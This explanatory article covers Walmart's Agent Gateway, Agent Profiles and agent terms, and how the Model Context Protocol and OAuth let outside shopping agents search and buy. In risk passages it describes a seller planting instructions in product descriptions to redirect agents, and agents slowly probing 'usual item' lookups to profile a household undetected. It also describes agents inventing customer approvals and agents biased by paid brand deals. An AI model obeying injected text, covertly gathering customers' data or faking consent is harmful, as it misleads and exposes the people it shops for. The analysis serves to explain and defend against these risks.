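# How the Walmart Agent Gateway exposes Walmart's store to outside AI agents

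## What Walmart announced and how agents shopped before

The Walmart Agent Gateway is a server that lets other companies' AI agents search the online stores of Walmart and its warehouse-club chain, Sam's Club, and place orders for customers. Walmart announced it on 21 October 2026, along with Agent Profiles, which give each agent its own entry in a customer's Walmart account, and a set of terms that agents must follow. The gateway uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Walmart has published only part of the design. Press reports cover some of the rest, and other parts have to be inferred.

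An AI agent here is software that uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write) to carry out a multi-step task for a person. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, contrasts agents with chatbots, which only answer questions. For example, a chatbot asked about blenders describes some, while a shopping agent searches for them, compares prices and can complete the purchase.

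The best-known examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, began as chatbots and have since added shopping. In January, Fortune (2026) described how customers would buy Walmart's goods through Gemini. A customer would ask which running shoes people recommend most, and Gemini would reply with items that may include some from Walmart or Sam's Club. The customer would then fill a basket and pay without leaving Gemini, and Walmart would handle the order. A question about getting a wine stain out of a rug could also bring up product links. The first version left out fresh food, frozen food and marketplace items.

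Meta's Muse is newer, released in September 2026 and only in the United States and Canada. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that it had more than 10 million downloads by late October, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI also launched always-on agents, called Dots, in September. On the day of Walmart's announcement, Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that works in the background across a user's connected apps and can buy things online with the user's approval.

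It is harder to say how many people buy this way. In its developer guidance, Mastercard cites an April 2026 figure from Visa that nearly 47% of American shoppers already use AI agents for at least one shopping activity. That would presumably include someone who asks an assistant to compare two vacuum cleaners and then buys one in a shop. Both card companies run programmes for payments by agents, so they have an interest in the trend looking large.

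### Shopping through a browser

An agent with no special connection to a store uses the store's website much as a person would. Mastercard says these agents navigate pages, fill in forms and go through the ordinary checkout.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to order dishwasher tablets and cat litter. The agent opens Walmart's site in a web browser, which may run on the customer's device or a remote computer, and signs in as the customer. It types "dishwasher tablets" into the search box, reads the results, picks a product and clicks the button to add it to the cart, then does the same for the cat litter. It then opens the cart, chooses a delivery time and places the order. At each step, the language model behind the agent reads the current page as an image or as code, chooses one action, carries it out and checks what changed.

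Walmart has two complaints about this, one of which concerns how agents operate a browser. In *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, an article for the marketing news site PPC Land, Rijo (2026) quotes Walmart as saying that agents in a browser follow "steps designed for people", that this "can be slow and error-prone", and that agents may get stuck.

Walmart's complaint seems plausible. Every click requires the agent to read the page and decide again, so an order of twenty groceries can take many rounds. A pop-up, a rearranged page, a question about substitutions or a security check can disrupt the agent, and an early mistake, such as choosing the wrong pack size, ends up in the order unless the agent or the customer notices it. But Walmart is not a neutral party, because an agent that switches from the browser to the gateway shops through a channel that Walmart designs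 and controls.

Walmart had already discussed the mismatch between agents and pages made for people in a May 2025 post on its strategy for agents. The post argued that agents shop in a fundamentally different way from humans and may be less influenced by pictures meant to stir emotion (Walmart, 2025). It called for new ways for agents to discover products, including advertising aimed at agents and an agent-specific version of search engine optimisation, the practice of making pages rank well in search results. Walmart was then presenting the difference partly as a marketing problem, and by October 2026 it was also presenting it as an obstacle to completing an order on the site at all.

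Walmart's other complaint is about record-keeping. Because the agent signs in with the customer's credentials, its purchases and the customer's "appear together, without any differentiation", in the words Rijo quotes. If a family buys milk by hand on Monday and its agent buys milk on Tuesday, the order history shows two purchases by the same account holder. Rijo points out that the household cannot tell from that history which items a person chose and which the agent chose.

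If the shared login works as logins generally do, an agent signed in as the customer could access whatever the customer can, including past orders, saved addresses and account settings. The customer would also have no separate way to revoke the agent's access, and might have to change the password or end the open session to shut it out.

Stores also have trouble recognising agents. *Walmart lets AI agents shop for customers* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Amazon, which blocks outside shopping agents, objected in September that Muse did not identify itself while browsing Amazon's site. If a retailer cannot recognise an agent, it cannot easily hold it to rules or determine later whether the customer or the software placed a disputed order.

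Before October, some agents could also reach Walmart's store through connections that Walmart had built with particular partners. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reported in March that Walmart was working directly with OpenAI and Google on shopping and checkout inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Walmart's October announcement, as Rijo quotes it, lists "conversational commerce integrations with Muse, ChatGPT, Gemini and others" among the places where the company already sells, along with its own AI shopping assistant, Sparky. Agents from companies without such an arrangement had to use the website.

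### The announcement of 21 October 2026

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026), a post on its corporate newsroom, introduces the gateway, Agent Profiles and the agent terms together as the company's alternative. Walmart says they let customers shop through AI assistants with more transparency, security, control and convenience. Rijo quotes Walmart as saying that shopping with an agent "won't be for everyone", and that it doesn't have to be.

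The gateway addresses the complaint that browsing is slow and error-prone by letting agents send requests straight to Walmart's systems and get data back, instead of reading pages and finding buttons. KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a Reuters report, describes the gateway as a platform that lets assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse connect directly with Walmart and Sam's Club to search for products and complete purchases.

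Walmart addresses the complaint about mixed-up orders with Agent Profiles. An Agent Profile is a separate entry in the customer's Walmart account for one agent, with its own permissions and purchase record. A customer who uses both Gemini and Muse would have two profiles and could see what each agent had bought. The customer can also set a spending limit, require approval for every order, or switch a profile off. Walmart compares this to adding a cardholder to a credit card.

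The agent terms are Walmart's rules for AI agents shopping at Walmart and Sam's Club. According to a report in The Verge that Sunil cites, an agent must, among other things, stay within what the shopper intends, not change the customer's payment method, and use only the information its task requires. Walmart says it will block agents that break the rules.

The gateway and the profiles depend on each other. According to Rijo's account of the post, Walmart automatically creates an Agent Profile the first time an agent shops through the gateway, and the customer then links that profile by signing in to Walmart. The customer no longer has to share a password with the agent, because the agent has its own identity within the account. This also seems to mean that an agent that keeps using the browser gets no profile, and that its purchases are still mixed in with the customer's own.

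The terms appear to apply beyond the gateway. Rijo describes them as rules for agents on Walmart and Sam's Club generally, with exclusion from Walmart's site as the penalty. That penalty would most affect agents that still shop through the site.

### What had opened by early December

The three parts became available at different times. Walmart introduced the terms with the announcement, and reporters quoted them within a day. Walmart calls the terms new, while James (2026) calls them updated in *Walmart welcomes external AI agents*, a brief for the trade publication Retail Dive.

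The gateway began as a beta, an early version for a limited group. EconoTimes' *Walmart Prepares AI Shopping Gateway With Customer Purchase Controls* (2026) reports that the beta starts with companies and developers, and that Walmart's page for the gateway describes access as limited and by invitation only. Rijo adds that the undated page invites agent developers to request access.

Reporters differed over how far along the gateway was. Reuters wrote that Walmart had "launched" it, and Sunil wrote that it was available in beta. EconoTimes wrote that the beta was about to begin, and James wrote that Walmart was building out the gateway. The safest reading is that developers could request access on 21 October. It is unclear whether any agent was already placing real orders through the gateway that day. The setup Walmart describes relies on an Agent Profile, which was not yet available to customers,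 so the earliest stage of the beta may have been mostly for building and testing.

The sources also disagree, though less, about Sam's Club. Walmart's wording covers both Walmart and Sam's Club, and Reuters reports that the gateway connects to both chains' systems. Sunil reports that Walmart plans to extend the tools to Sam's Club, which suggests a later start there.

Walmart's post promised Agent Profiles "in the next month" without giving a date. Counted strictly from 21 October, that month ended on 21 November. Reuters reported the phrase as "next month", which would allow until the end of November, and Rijo took it to mean a launch by late November, ahead of the busiest weeks of the holiday season. On 29 October, PYMNTS's *Walmart and Home Depot Set the Rules for AI Shoppers* (2026) described the profiles as set to launch in November. On 16 November, *AI代购这扇门，亚马逊关门沃尔玛开* (2026), an article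 on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), described Walmart as preparing to launch them.

By 6 December 2026, the deadline had passed on either reading, and no announcement or report of a launch had appeared. Public evidence doesn't show whether Walmart is late or has opened the profiles to some customers without publicity, as companies often do with new account features.

More recently, on 3 December, Manic (2026) wrote in *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* that Walmart decides which products Muse, an outside agent, gets to choose from. Muse could be getting those products through the gateway or through the integration that Walmart had already listed in October. Neither would show that customers can set up an Agent Profile.

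Walmart told Reuters that the tools will be available to everyone with a Walmart account, including those without Walmart+, its paid membership. But a profile is created when an agent first shops through the gateway, so a customer whose agent lacks access would have no profile to link. As long as access is by invitation, the number of customers who can use profiles once they open will depend more on which agents Walmart invites than on its rules for customers.

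## How an agent calls a store through the Model Context Protocol

According to *Walmart впроваджує агентську комерцію, запускаючи власний Agent Gateway* (Сизов, 2026), the gateway is an MCP server that approved agents connect to. Walmart's messages are not public, but the MCP specification defines the format of MCP messages.

The Model Context Protocol overview describes a host, a client and a server. The host is the AI application, such as ChatGPT. The client is a connector inside the host, and the server is the outside service, in this case the Walmart Agent Gateway. The language model never contacts the server directly. It outputs the name of a tool and the inputs for it, and the client sends these to the server in a message.

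A tool is a function that the server offers, such as a product search. Servers can also offer documents and ready-made prompts, but shopping depends mainly on tools. The client and server exchange messages in JSON, a text format made of labelled values, and follow JSON-RPC, a convention for asking another computer to run a function. Each request has an ID, which the server repeats in its reply so that the client can match the two.

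### The revision current in December 2026

MCP's maintainers name each revision by its date. The current revision, 2026-07-28, replaced 2025-11-25. The next should arrive on 30 March 2027, according to lead maintainers Delimarsky and Soria Parra (2026) in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*.

The July revision changed how a client connects. Previously, client and server began with a handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and on what each could do. The server could then issue a session ID. The client had to repeat this ID in every later request, which tied the client to the machine that had issued the ID, according to a post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

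The maintainers removed both the handshake and the session. Every request now includes its protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any of the server's machines can answer it. Those machines no longer need shared storage to keep track of sessions, according to the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026). That should suit a large store, which can add machines in a busy week without tracking which one each agent last used. A client can still send a `server/discover` request first to find out what a server supports, but it doesn't have to.

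It is unclear which revision of the protocol the gateway uses. According to the Model Context Protocol developer guide *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, software built with the official TypeScript toolkit keeps using the 2025 version until a developer opts in to the new one. A server launched in October 2026 could therefore use either. For a simple product search, the two versions differ mainly in the opening handshake.

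### One product search, step by step

Suppose a customer asks an agent for ground coffee under $12, delivered to postcode 72712. The messages below illustrate the exchange under the July revision. They are not Walmart's real messages, and the tool, product numbers and prices are invented. To keep the examples short, each request omits the block that gives the protocol version and the client's capabilities.

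The client first sends a `tools/list` request, which asks the server what tools it has. The server returns a list, here with a single entry:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 41,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "tools": [
      {
        "name": "search_products",
        "description": "Find products deliverable to a postcode",
        "inputSchema": {
          "type": "object",
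          "properties": {
            "query": { "type": "string" },
            "postcode": { "type": "string" },
            "max_price": { "type": "number" }
          },
          "required": ["query", "postcode"]
        }
      }
    ],
    "ttlMs": 600000,
    "cacheScope": "private"
  }
}
```

The model uses the description to judge when the tool would help. The input schema lists the inputs, their types, and which ones are required. The last two fields, which the July revision made mandatory, allow the client to reuse this list for ten minutes (600,000 milliseconds) but don't allow shared systems between the server and the client to store it.

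Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these messages, allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. An agent with permission to search but not to buy might never see a tool for placing orders.

The host gives the list to the model along with the customer's request. The model picks `search_products` and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call:

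```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_products",
    "arguments": {
      "query": "ground coffee",
      "postcode": "72712",
      "max_price": 12
    }
  }
}
```

The server checks the inputs, runs the search and replies:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 42,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "Two coffees found, both $8.50" }
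    ],
    "structuredContent": {
      "products": [
        {
          "product_id": "C-1001",
          "name": "Ground coffee, medium roast, 12 oz",
          "price_usd": 8.50
        },
        {
          "product_id": "C-1002",
          "name": "Ground coffee, medium roast, decaf, 12 oz",
          "price_usd": 8.50
        }
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The reply contains the result twice, as text and as structured data that ordinary software can process. (A real server would normally repeat the full data in the text.) If the server publishes a schema for its results, its replies must follow that schema and the client should check that they do. The host then passes the result to the model, which may answer the customer, search again or buy something.

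If the model had sent a four-digit postcode, the server could have returned a result marked as an error, with a sentence explaining the problem. The specification recommends that clients pass such errors to the model, because the model can often correct the input and try again. A request for a tool that doesn't exist produces a different kind of error, which the model is less likely to fix.

Buying the coffee would take further calls, and without a session the server needs another way to identify the basket in each call. In the specification's example, one tool creates a shopping basket and returns an ID, which the model includes whenever it adds an item. The server should check on every call that the caller is allowed to use that basket, and not rely on the ID alone. The specification also advises servers to tell the model when a basket will expire.

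A server can also ask for input partway through a call. It returns a result marked `input_required` with its question, and the client gets an answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement, Inian Parameshwaran of the database company Supabase says this will let the company's tools confirm the cost of a new project with the user before creating it. A store could use this to show a customer the final total before taking an order.

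### How the server learns whose account it is acting on

A store could answer a search for coffee without knowing who is asking, but an order has to belong to someone's account. MCP uses OAuth for this, a standard that lets an application use part of a person's account without receiving the password. For example, people use OAuth when they let a photo-printing site fetch pictures from their online storage.

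Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes this optional for MCP servers in general and sets out the steps for those that use it:

1. The client sends a request without any proof of permission. The server refuses it and points the client to a document naming the authorisation server, the system that handles sign-in.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server and opens a sign-in page in the customer's browser.
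3. The customer signs in on that page and approves the access that the client has requested.
4. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that it attaches to every later request.

The refusal in the first step is a normal part of the process. It spares the agent from guessing where to ask for permission, according to a walk-through from the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project. The client also creates a secret before the customer signs in and must prove in the last step that it holds the secret, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.

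The server can use the token to identify the customer who approved the access. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies, points out in *What is MCP authorization?* (2026) that the agent never holds the customer's password. This depends on the customer typing the password personally. An agent that also controls the customer's browser might be able to see the password in the browser.

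Each token has a scope, meaning the set of actions it permits. Each server defines its own scopes, so a store might have one for searching and another for placing orders. If an agent with only the search scope tried to order, the server would reject the request and name the missing scope, and the client could then send the customer back to the sign-in page to approve it. A scope is only a label and doesn't track spending, so to enforce a rule such as "no more than $50 a week", the store's own systems would have to keep a running total of what the agent has spent.

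Access tokens also expire, and the server must reject an expired one, so the client then needs a new token. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can exchange for a new access token without the customer signing in again. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens because requests made with a stolen token look legitimate to the server. If a token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour, unless the thief also has the refresh token.

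A server must also reject any token that was not issued for it, so a token for one store cannot be used at another, unlike a stolen password, which may work wherever the customer has reused it.

Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists several ways the July revision tightened this process. If an authorisation server includes its identity in its reply, the client must now check that this identity matches the server it meant to use. This guards against a malicious authorisation server that tricks the client into handing over a code issued by an honest one. Clients must also keep separate credentials for each authorisation server.

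Many clients used to identify themselves by registering automatically with each authorisation server. The maintainers now prefer that a client's maker publish a description of the client at a web address the maker controls, and that address serves as the client's ID. Automatic registration still works for now. A maker and a store can also agree on an ID in advance, which would suit an invitation-only gateway.

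The client's ID matters because a server cannot trust the name a client gives in its ordinary requests. Clients are supposed to include a name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify them and advises against using them for security decisions. Any program could call itself Muse, so MCP doesn't automatically solve the problem that Amazon complained of. A store has to recognise an agent by the client's registered ID and its tokens.

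MCP is harder to use for agents that work while the customer is away, because its authorisation is still built around a person approving access in a browser (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *The New MCP Roadmap*). An agent that reorders coffee every month would have to rely on an approval the customer gave earlier. The maintainers want a standard way for servers to recognise cloud agents with their own identities, and for an agent to pass on part of its authority to another, but they had not finished that work in August.

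### Which errors structured calls remove

Structured calls remove the errors that come from reading and clicking through web pages. The price is labelled, so the agent doesn't have to work out which number on a page is the price, and each product has its own ID. The server can immediately reject a call that lacks a postcode, so the agent doesn't unknowingly use results for the wrong town.

The schema only checks the form of the inputs. If the model swaps two digits of the postcode and sends 27712, the server receives a valid postcode in North Carolina instead of one in Arkansas. The two coffees in the example have the same price, size and roast, and a model that overlooks the word "decaf" can put the wrong one in the basket with a valid call. The schema also can't catch a wrong guess about what a customer meant by "the usual coffee".

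A lost reply can also lead to a duplicate order. Under the July revision, a client whose connection breaks before the reply arrives must send the request again with a new ID. Repeating a search is harmless, but the store may have already processed an order, and the second request could buy the coffee twice unless the store recognises the repeat, for instance because that basket has already been paid for. A browser agent can make the same mistake by clicking "Place order" again after a page freezes, so the store needs that check whether agents use structured calls or a browser.

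Misleading text can reach the model by either route. A seller could put instructions for shopping agents in a product description, such as a command to ignore cheaper alternatives. The Model Context Protocol page on tools requires servers to clean up what their tools return and recommends that clients check results before passing them to the model, but either step may miss a cleverly worded description.

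The agent can also work with less of the customer's data than under a shared login, because it receives only what the server's tools return. Сизов reports that, according to Walmart, the gateway will be able to help customers buy their usual brands without giving the agent their personal information or purchase history directly. MCP would allow this because the server could look up past orders itself and return only the matching product. The agent would still learn a little, since the product returned for a request like "my usual coffee" shows which coffee the customer usually buys.

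### What the protocol does not settle

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) cannot ensure that an agent is honest. The protocol's overview states that hosts must obtain the user's explicit consent before calling any tool, but also that the protocol itself cannot enforce this. The page on tools only recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call and that clients ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, so a client can ignore both and still follow the specification. An agent whose maker was paid to favour one brand of coffee could also send messages that look just like any other agent's.

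A store can ask the customer for confirmation partway through a call, but if the question goes through the client, so does the answer, and the store can't tell whether the customer gave it or the agent made it up. MCP's stronger option is for the server to supply a web address where the customer responds outside the client. If the store runs that page and the customer signs in to it, the store has its own record of the approval. It still has to trust that the customer clicked the button, rather than an agent operating the customer's browser.

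The server also can do little to check whether an order matches what the customer wanted. It receives the tool's inputs, such as "ground coffee" and a maximum price, but usually not the conversation that led to them. If the customer had mentioned that the coffee was for a guest who avoids caffeine, only the agent would have the information needed to rule out regular coffee. Sending the store the whole conversation would help, but it would reveal far more of the customer's private information than the store needs to sell coffee.

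MCP has no rule for whether the customer, the agent's maker or the store pays when the wrong coffee arrives. That depends on the store's terms and return policy, the agreements between the companies, the card network's rules and consumer law. The store's records may show a valid token, a permitted scope and a correctly formed order, which is good evidence that the agent had access to the account, but they don't determine who should pay.

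## What agents can search, put in a cart and buy

Reports of the launch agree that agents can search for products and complete purchases through the gateway. Reuters reports that they can do both at Walmart and Sam's Club. Walmart also describes a way for agents to find the items a customer usually buys and promises that agents will see the same prices as people.

The coverage has much less detail on the steps between finding a product and paying for it. It doesn't list the gateway's tools or explain how cart calls work, how an agent picks a delivery or pickup slot, what happens when an item is out of stock, or which goods agents can't buy. Walmart may have given these details to the developers it invited.

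A hypothetical order shows how the functions could work together. A customer asks an agent for ground coffee and the household's usual detergent and nappies. The cart step and the exact content of each message are guesses.

| Step | The agent sends | Walmart returns | Walmart keeps back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | "ground coffee" | Several coffees, including one at $14 | Possibly the customer's address |
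| Usual items | "usual detergent" and "usual nappies" | A detergent at $20 and a pack of nappies at $29 | The rest of the purchase history |
| Cart | The three products and their quantities | A cart worth $63 | Possibly anything already in the customer's own cart |
| Review | A request for the final cost | Offers, fees and the total | Card details |

### Searching for products

The gateway lets an agent search Walmart's online inventory, according to Сизов. To find the coffee, the agent would send a short description, perhaps with a size or a maximum price, and get back a list of products.

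Walmart fills many online orders from its stores, so what is in stock depends on where the customer lives. Either the agent must send a location with the search, or Walmart must use the address saved in the customer's account. Using the saved address would reveal less to the agent, which could ask for delivery to "home" without learning the address. It would also fit Walmart's rule that agents may access only the information a task requires, but Walmart may still have chosen to make agents send a location.

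Searches through the gateway would also give Walmart the query and, once the customer has linked the agent, the account behind it. Walmart wouldn't learn why the agent chose the $14 coffee unless the agent included a reason. Amazon may learn less when Muse searches its store. Greg Buzek, president of the retail research firm IHL Group, said Muse can collect Amazon's prices and product descriptions, while Amazon may not learn who is shopping, what they want or why they chose one product over another, 虎嗅网 reports.

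It is less clear whether a search covers Walmart's marketplace, where other companies sell through Walmart's site. MediaPost's *Walmart Defines Agent Shopping In Move Toward AI-Driven Retail* (2026) describes agent shopping across the retailer's websites and marketplace, which suggests that the gateway includes marketplace goods. But that description covers both the gateway and Walmart's terms for agents, which seem to apply also to agents that use the website, so the mention of the marketplace may not refer to the gateway. Walmart's first shopping integration with Gemini left out marketplace items. If the gateway includes them, its results should name the seller, since shipping times and return conditions can differ from Walmart's.

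The same Gemini integration also left out fresh and frozen food. The gateway probably includes at least some fresh food, because Walmart gives bread and milk as examples of what an agent might buy. It probably also limits goods that need a prescription or an age check, such as medicines and alcohol, since an agent can't show identification.

Many customers may only want agents to search. In a Gartner survey of American consumers cited by 虎嗅网, only 11% were willing to let AI make the purchase decision for low-risk everyday goods, while 31% were willing to let it narrow down the options. In another Gartner survey, 54% of recent users of AI shopping tools said they had to recheck all the information the tools gave them. Current prices and stock directly from Walmart's systems should remove one reason for rechecking, but customers would still have to check that the agent understood what they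 wanted.

### Finding a customer's usual items

In a statement that Sunil quotes, Walmart says it will help agents find the items a customer always buys, such as sourdough bread or a particular milk, "without sharing the customer's broader shopping history with the agent".

Walmart hasn't explained how this works. If its server searches the past orders itself, as MCP allows, the agent would receive only the matching detergent and its current price, not the date the customer last bought it, the price they paid or the other items in the order.

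An agent signed in to the website as the customer could find the same detergent by opening the order history. It would also see everything else on the page, which might include medicines or a birthday present, and the agent's maker might store all of it. If the household has bought 400 different products over three years, the order history could reveal all of them, while matching on Walmart's side would reveal only the detergent and the nappies.

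Keeping the purchase history private also prevents the agent from checking the match. Suppose the household bought one detergent ten times and then switched to an unscented one, which it has bought twice. A rule that picks the most frequent purchase would return the old detergent, while a rule that picks the most recent would return the new one. With the full history, an agent could notice the switch and ask the customer about it. Because the agent receives only one product, the customer has to catch any mistake when reviewing the order.

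#### What an agent could still infer

Even a single answer that gives a household's usual brand of nappies suggests that there is a baby at home, and the size suggests roughly how heavy the baby is. An agent that repeats the query every month can detect when the household moves up a size and eventually stops buying nappies.

An agent could also work through the store category by category, asking, for example, for the customer's usual dog food, then glucose test strips, then pregnancy tests. Learning that there is no usual item also helps, because a household that never buys pet food probably has no pet. With 200 such questions, an agent could put together a fairly full picture of the household without seeing an order history.

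The agent terms should rule this out, because an agent that is buying coffee doesn't need to know about glucose strips. Enforcing the rule is harder, because Walmart sees only the agent's question and can't easily tell whether the customer asked for that product. An agent that asked about 200 categories in an hour and ordered nothing would look suspicious, but one that mixed five extra questions a week into real shopping would cover the same categories in 40 weeks, and each question would look ordinary.

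Walmart could make such probing harder in several ways, though there is no public evidence on whether it does:

- It could limit how many usual items an agent can look up for each order. This would get in the way of a customer who wants to restock the whole kitchen.
- It could refuse to match sensitive products, such as those related to health. Customers would then have to name these products themselves.
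- It could place the usual item among other search results without marking it. The agent would learn less, but it would also be more likely to buy the wrong one.
- It could show customers which items an agent has looked up. That would work only if customers read the list.

None of this would stop an agent from keeping a record of the orders it places. If a family buys all its groceries through Muse for a year, Meta may hold a record of those purchases. Matching on Walmart's side therefore mainly protects purchases the customer made before using the agent, whether by hand or through a different agent.

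In its January announcement with Google, Walmart (2026) said that customers who link their accounts would get suggestions in Gemini based on their past purchases. Such suggestions can reveal information that nobody asked for. For example, an assistant that sees a suggestion for a particular water filter can infer that the customer probably owns the matching jug. It is unclear whether the gateway will also offer suggestions or only answer requests for specific items.

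### Seeing prices, offers and fees

Walmart promises to show agents the same prices as people, and to show them any offers and fees before a purchase, according to EconoTimes. "We price products, not people," the company said. If a bag of coffee costs $14 on the website, it should cost $14 through the gateway at the same moment and for the same delivery address.

The promise rules out both a surcharge and a special discount on orders from agents. Walmart's slogan seems to go further and rule out personalised pricing, where a store bases the price on what it knows about the buyer. Agents make this a reasonable worry, because they may reveal how much a customer is willing to pay. A person browsing for coffee rarely tells the store their budget, but an agent might send a maximum price of $15 with its first search.

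A store that knows an agent's maximum price can steer it toward more expensive products without changing any prices. Suppose Walmart stocks similar coffees at $9, $12 and $14. If an agent has a $15 maximum, the server could list the $14 coffee first or leave out the $9 one. Every price would match the website, but a customer who bought the $14 coffee would pay $5 more than necessary. There is no evidence that Walmart does this, but the promise as reported covers only the price of each product, not which products an agent sees or in what order.

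Customers who are charged the same prices can also end up with different totals, because delivery fees can depend on membership, delivery speed and order size. If two customers each buy $63 of goods, a Walmart+ member may get free delivery while the other pays a fee. An agent comparing Walmart with another store therefore needs both prices and fees before it recommends where to buy. Walmart commits only to showing fees before purchase, so the agent might not see them until it has filled a cart.

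A customer can check the promise for a single product by opening its page on Walmart's site while the agent is shopping. The customer has to use the same address, seller and delivery method, and compare quickly because online prices can change. Outsiders would need many such comparisons to detect a pattern, which is difficult while access to the gateway is by invitation.

### Filling a cart and preparing the order

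Approved agents can search for products, add them to a cart, place orders and track deliveries, according to an article that 虎嗅网 reposted from a WeChat account. The article gives no source for this, and the other reports mention only searching and buying, so the cart and delivery tracking are plausible but unconfirmed.

An agent could order several products without a cart by keeping its own list and sending them all in a single order. But if Walmart stored the cart, the customer could open it in Walmart's app, remove one product and leave the rest. Walmart could also check stock and work out fees before the agent tries to buy.

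Two other companies have published more about their own MCP servers for shopping. Shopify provides the software behind many online shops. As of November 2025, its developer guide *Agentic commerce has arrived* described a server that lets agents search hundreds of millions of products, manage a "universal cart" for goods from several merchants, and go through checkout. Walmart runs its own stores, so it has less need for such a cart, though an order with marketplace items would also involve several sellers.

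Salesforce, a business software company, offers a more limited set of tools to merchants who use its online shop software. As of July 2026, Salesforce's *Agentic MCP Shopper Tools Quick Start (Pilot)* listed tools for searching a merchant's products, showing their details and images, adding them to a cart and linking to the checkout page. The agent can give the customer that link to finish the order on the merchant's own page, whereas Walmart says its gateway is meant to let the agent complete the purchase.

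That makes the missing details about delivery and substitutions more important. A person at checkout can see that the evening slot is full and pick the morning instead. An agent that completes the order needs the available slots as data and a way to reserve one. If the agent then waits two hours for the customer to approve the order, the slot may be gone unless Walmart holds it.

Substitutions are harder, because they can come up after the agent has finished. Suppose the $29 nappies sell out while a worker is collecting the order, and the closest alternative costs $34. The goods would now cost $68 instead of $63. Walmart could ask the customer, ask the agent, follow a preference the customer set earlier, or leave the nappies out. Asking the agent works only if it is still running and Walmart can contact it. A preference set in advance avoids that problem, but it needs to cover size as well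 as price, since nappies in the wrong size are useless.

In the Gemini integration, Walmart says customers with linked accounts can combine an order with items already in their Walmart or Sam's Club cart. This avoids a second delivery, but if the assistant can see the combined cart, it can also see what the customer added by hand. If the gateway instead gives each agent a separate cart, the agent can't see those items, and the customer may end up with two deliveries or duplicate items.

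In the invented order, everything is in stock, the agent's cart is separate, and no offers, fees or taxes apply. The coffee at $14, the detergent at $20 and the nappies at $29 come to $63. Once the agent has the total, it asks to place the order, which needs the customer's approval.

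## Which agents Walmart admits and the rules they accept

An agent can use the gateway only after Walmart admits it, and by early December 2026 Meta's Muse was the only agent Walmart was publicly known to have admitted. ChatGPT and Gemini reach Walmart's store through separate, older connections, and Claude has no known connection to the store. Walmart's agent terms appear to apply even to agents it has not invited.

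### How an agent's maker gets in

Developers request access for their agents on a beta page on Walmart.com, and Walmart chooses whom to invite. Walmart publishes no eligibility rules, review steps, waiting times or fees, so a developer who gets no reply can't tell whether the request is still pending or has been refused.

The closest thing to a criterion for admitting agents predates the gateway. In July 2025, Hari Vasudev, chief technology officer of Walmart's US business, told the Fortune reporter Del Rey (2025) that he wanted to make the technology as open as he could. He said that whether Walmart worked with a particular AI company would depend on "the economics and the business model and the relationships", and that other people at Walmart would decide.

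Those considerations favour large companies. Meta can offer Walmart access to Muse's many users. A start-up with 500 users would bring in few orders, and checking its agent might take Walmart as long as checking Meta's. Still, the beta is meant for developers as well as companies, so Walmart hasn't ruled out small agent makers.

Walmart could charge agent makers for access or pay them a commission on the orders they bring. In a report by PYMNTS, 80% of merchants expected to pay a fee or commission on sales made by agents. A 3% commission on a $63 order, for example, would cost the store $1.89. There is no public evidence of what Walmart and Meta agreed.

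Walmart probably also checks how an agent behaves before letting it place real orders. MCP can't force an agent to ask its user before buying, so Walmart has to trust the agent's maker to ensure this or test the agent. Walmart also needs to know which company is behind the agent so it knows whom to contact when orders go wrong.

### Muse, the first known agent on the gateway

Shortly before Black Friday (27 November), Walmart announced that customers could shop its deals through Muse. According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ агент Muse взявся обслуговувати Чорну п'ятницю Walmart*, the shopping works through the gateway. The customer opens the Muse app, signs in to Walmart and returns to Muse to shop. Muse sends each request to Walmart, which returns matching products and helps fill a cart.

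The Muse launch clears up two things that were uncertain in October. The gateway does handle carts in some form, and Walmart seems to have introduced Agent Profiles with the launch, at least for Muse users. Сизов reports that these users can set spending limits, require approval, review the agent's orders and delete its profile, which are the controls Walmart had promised for Agent Profiles.

It is less clear how much of the store Muse covers. AiSeek's *Walmart opens Black Friday shopping through Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026), an automated news summary, describes the partnership as tied to Black Friday offers, although finding and comparing products would be just as useful for a weekly grocery order. The connection seems to have outlasted the sale, since on 3 December Manic still described Muse as choosing from products Walmart selects. Manic added that neither shoppers nor sellers can see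 how Walmart ranks those products.

### The evidence on ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

ChatGPT probably hadn't joined the gateway by late November. The main evidence that it had is a Reuters report from 21 October, which names ChatGPT, Gemini and Muse as examples of assistants that the gateway allows to connect. Reuters may have been describing what the gateway is for, not reporting that any of the three had connected, since Muse didn't launch on it until about five weeks later.

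Reuters may have taken its examples from Walmart's post, which Rijo quotes as listing the same three among the places where Walmart already sells. Two of those connections were months old by then, since Walmart had mentioned "integrations with ChatGPT and Gemini" in an earlier post about its AI strategy.

In reporting on Muse, Сизов writes that Walmart plans to open the gateway to more developers and AI platforms, so Muse may eventually be just one of several assistants that can shop there. That wording also suggests that ChatGPT did not yet have access.

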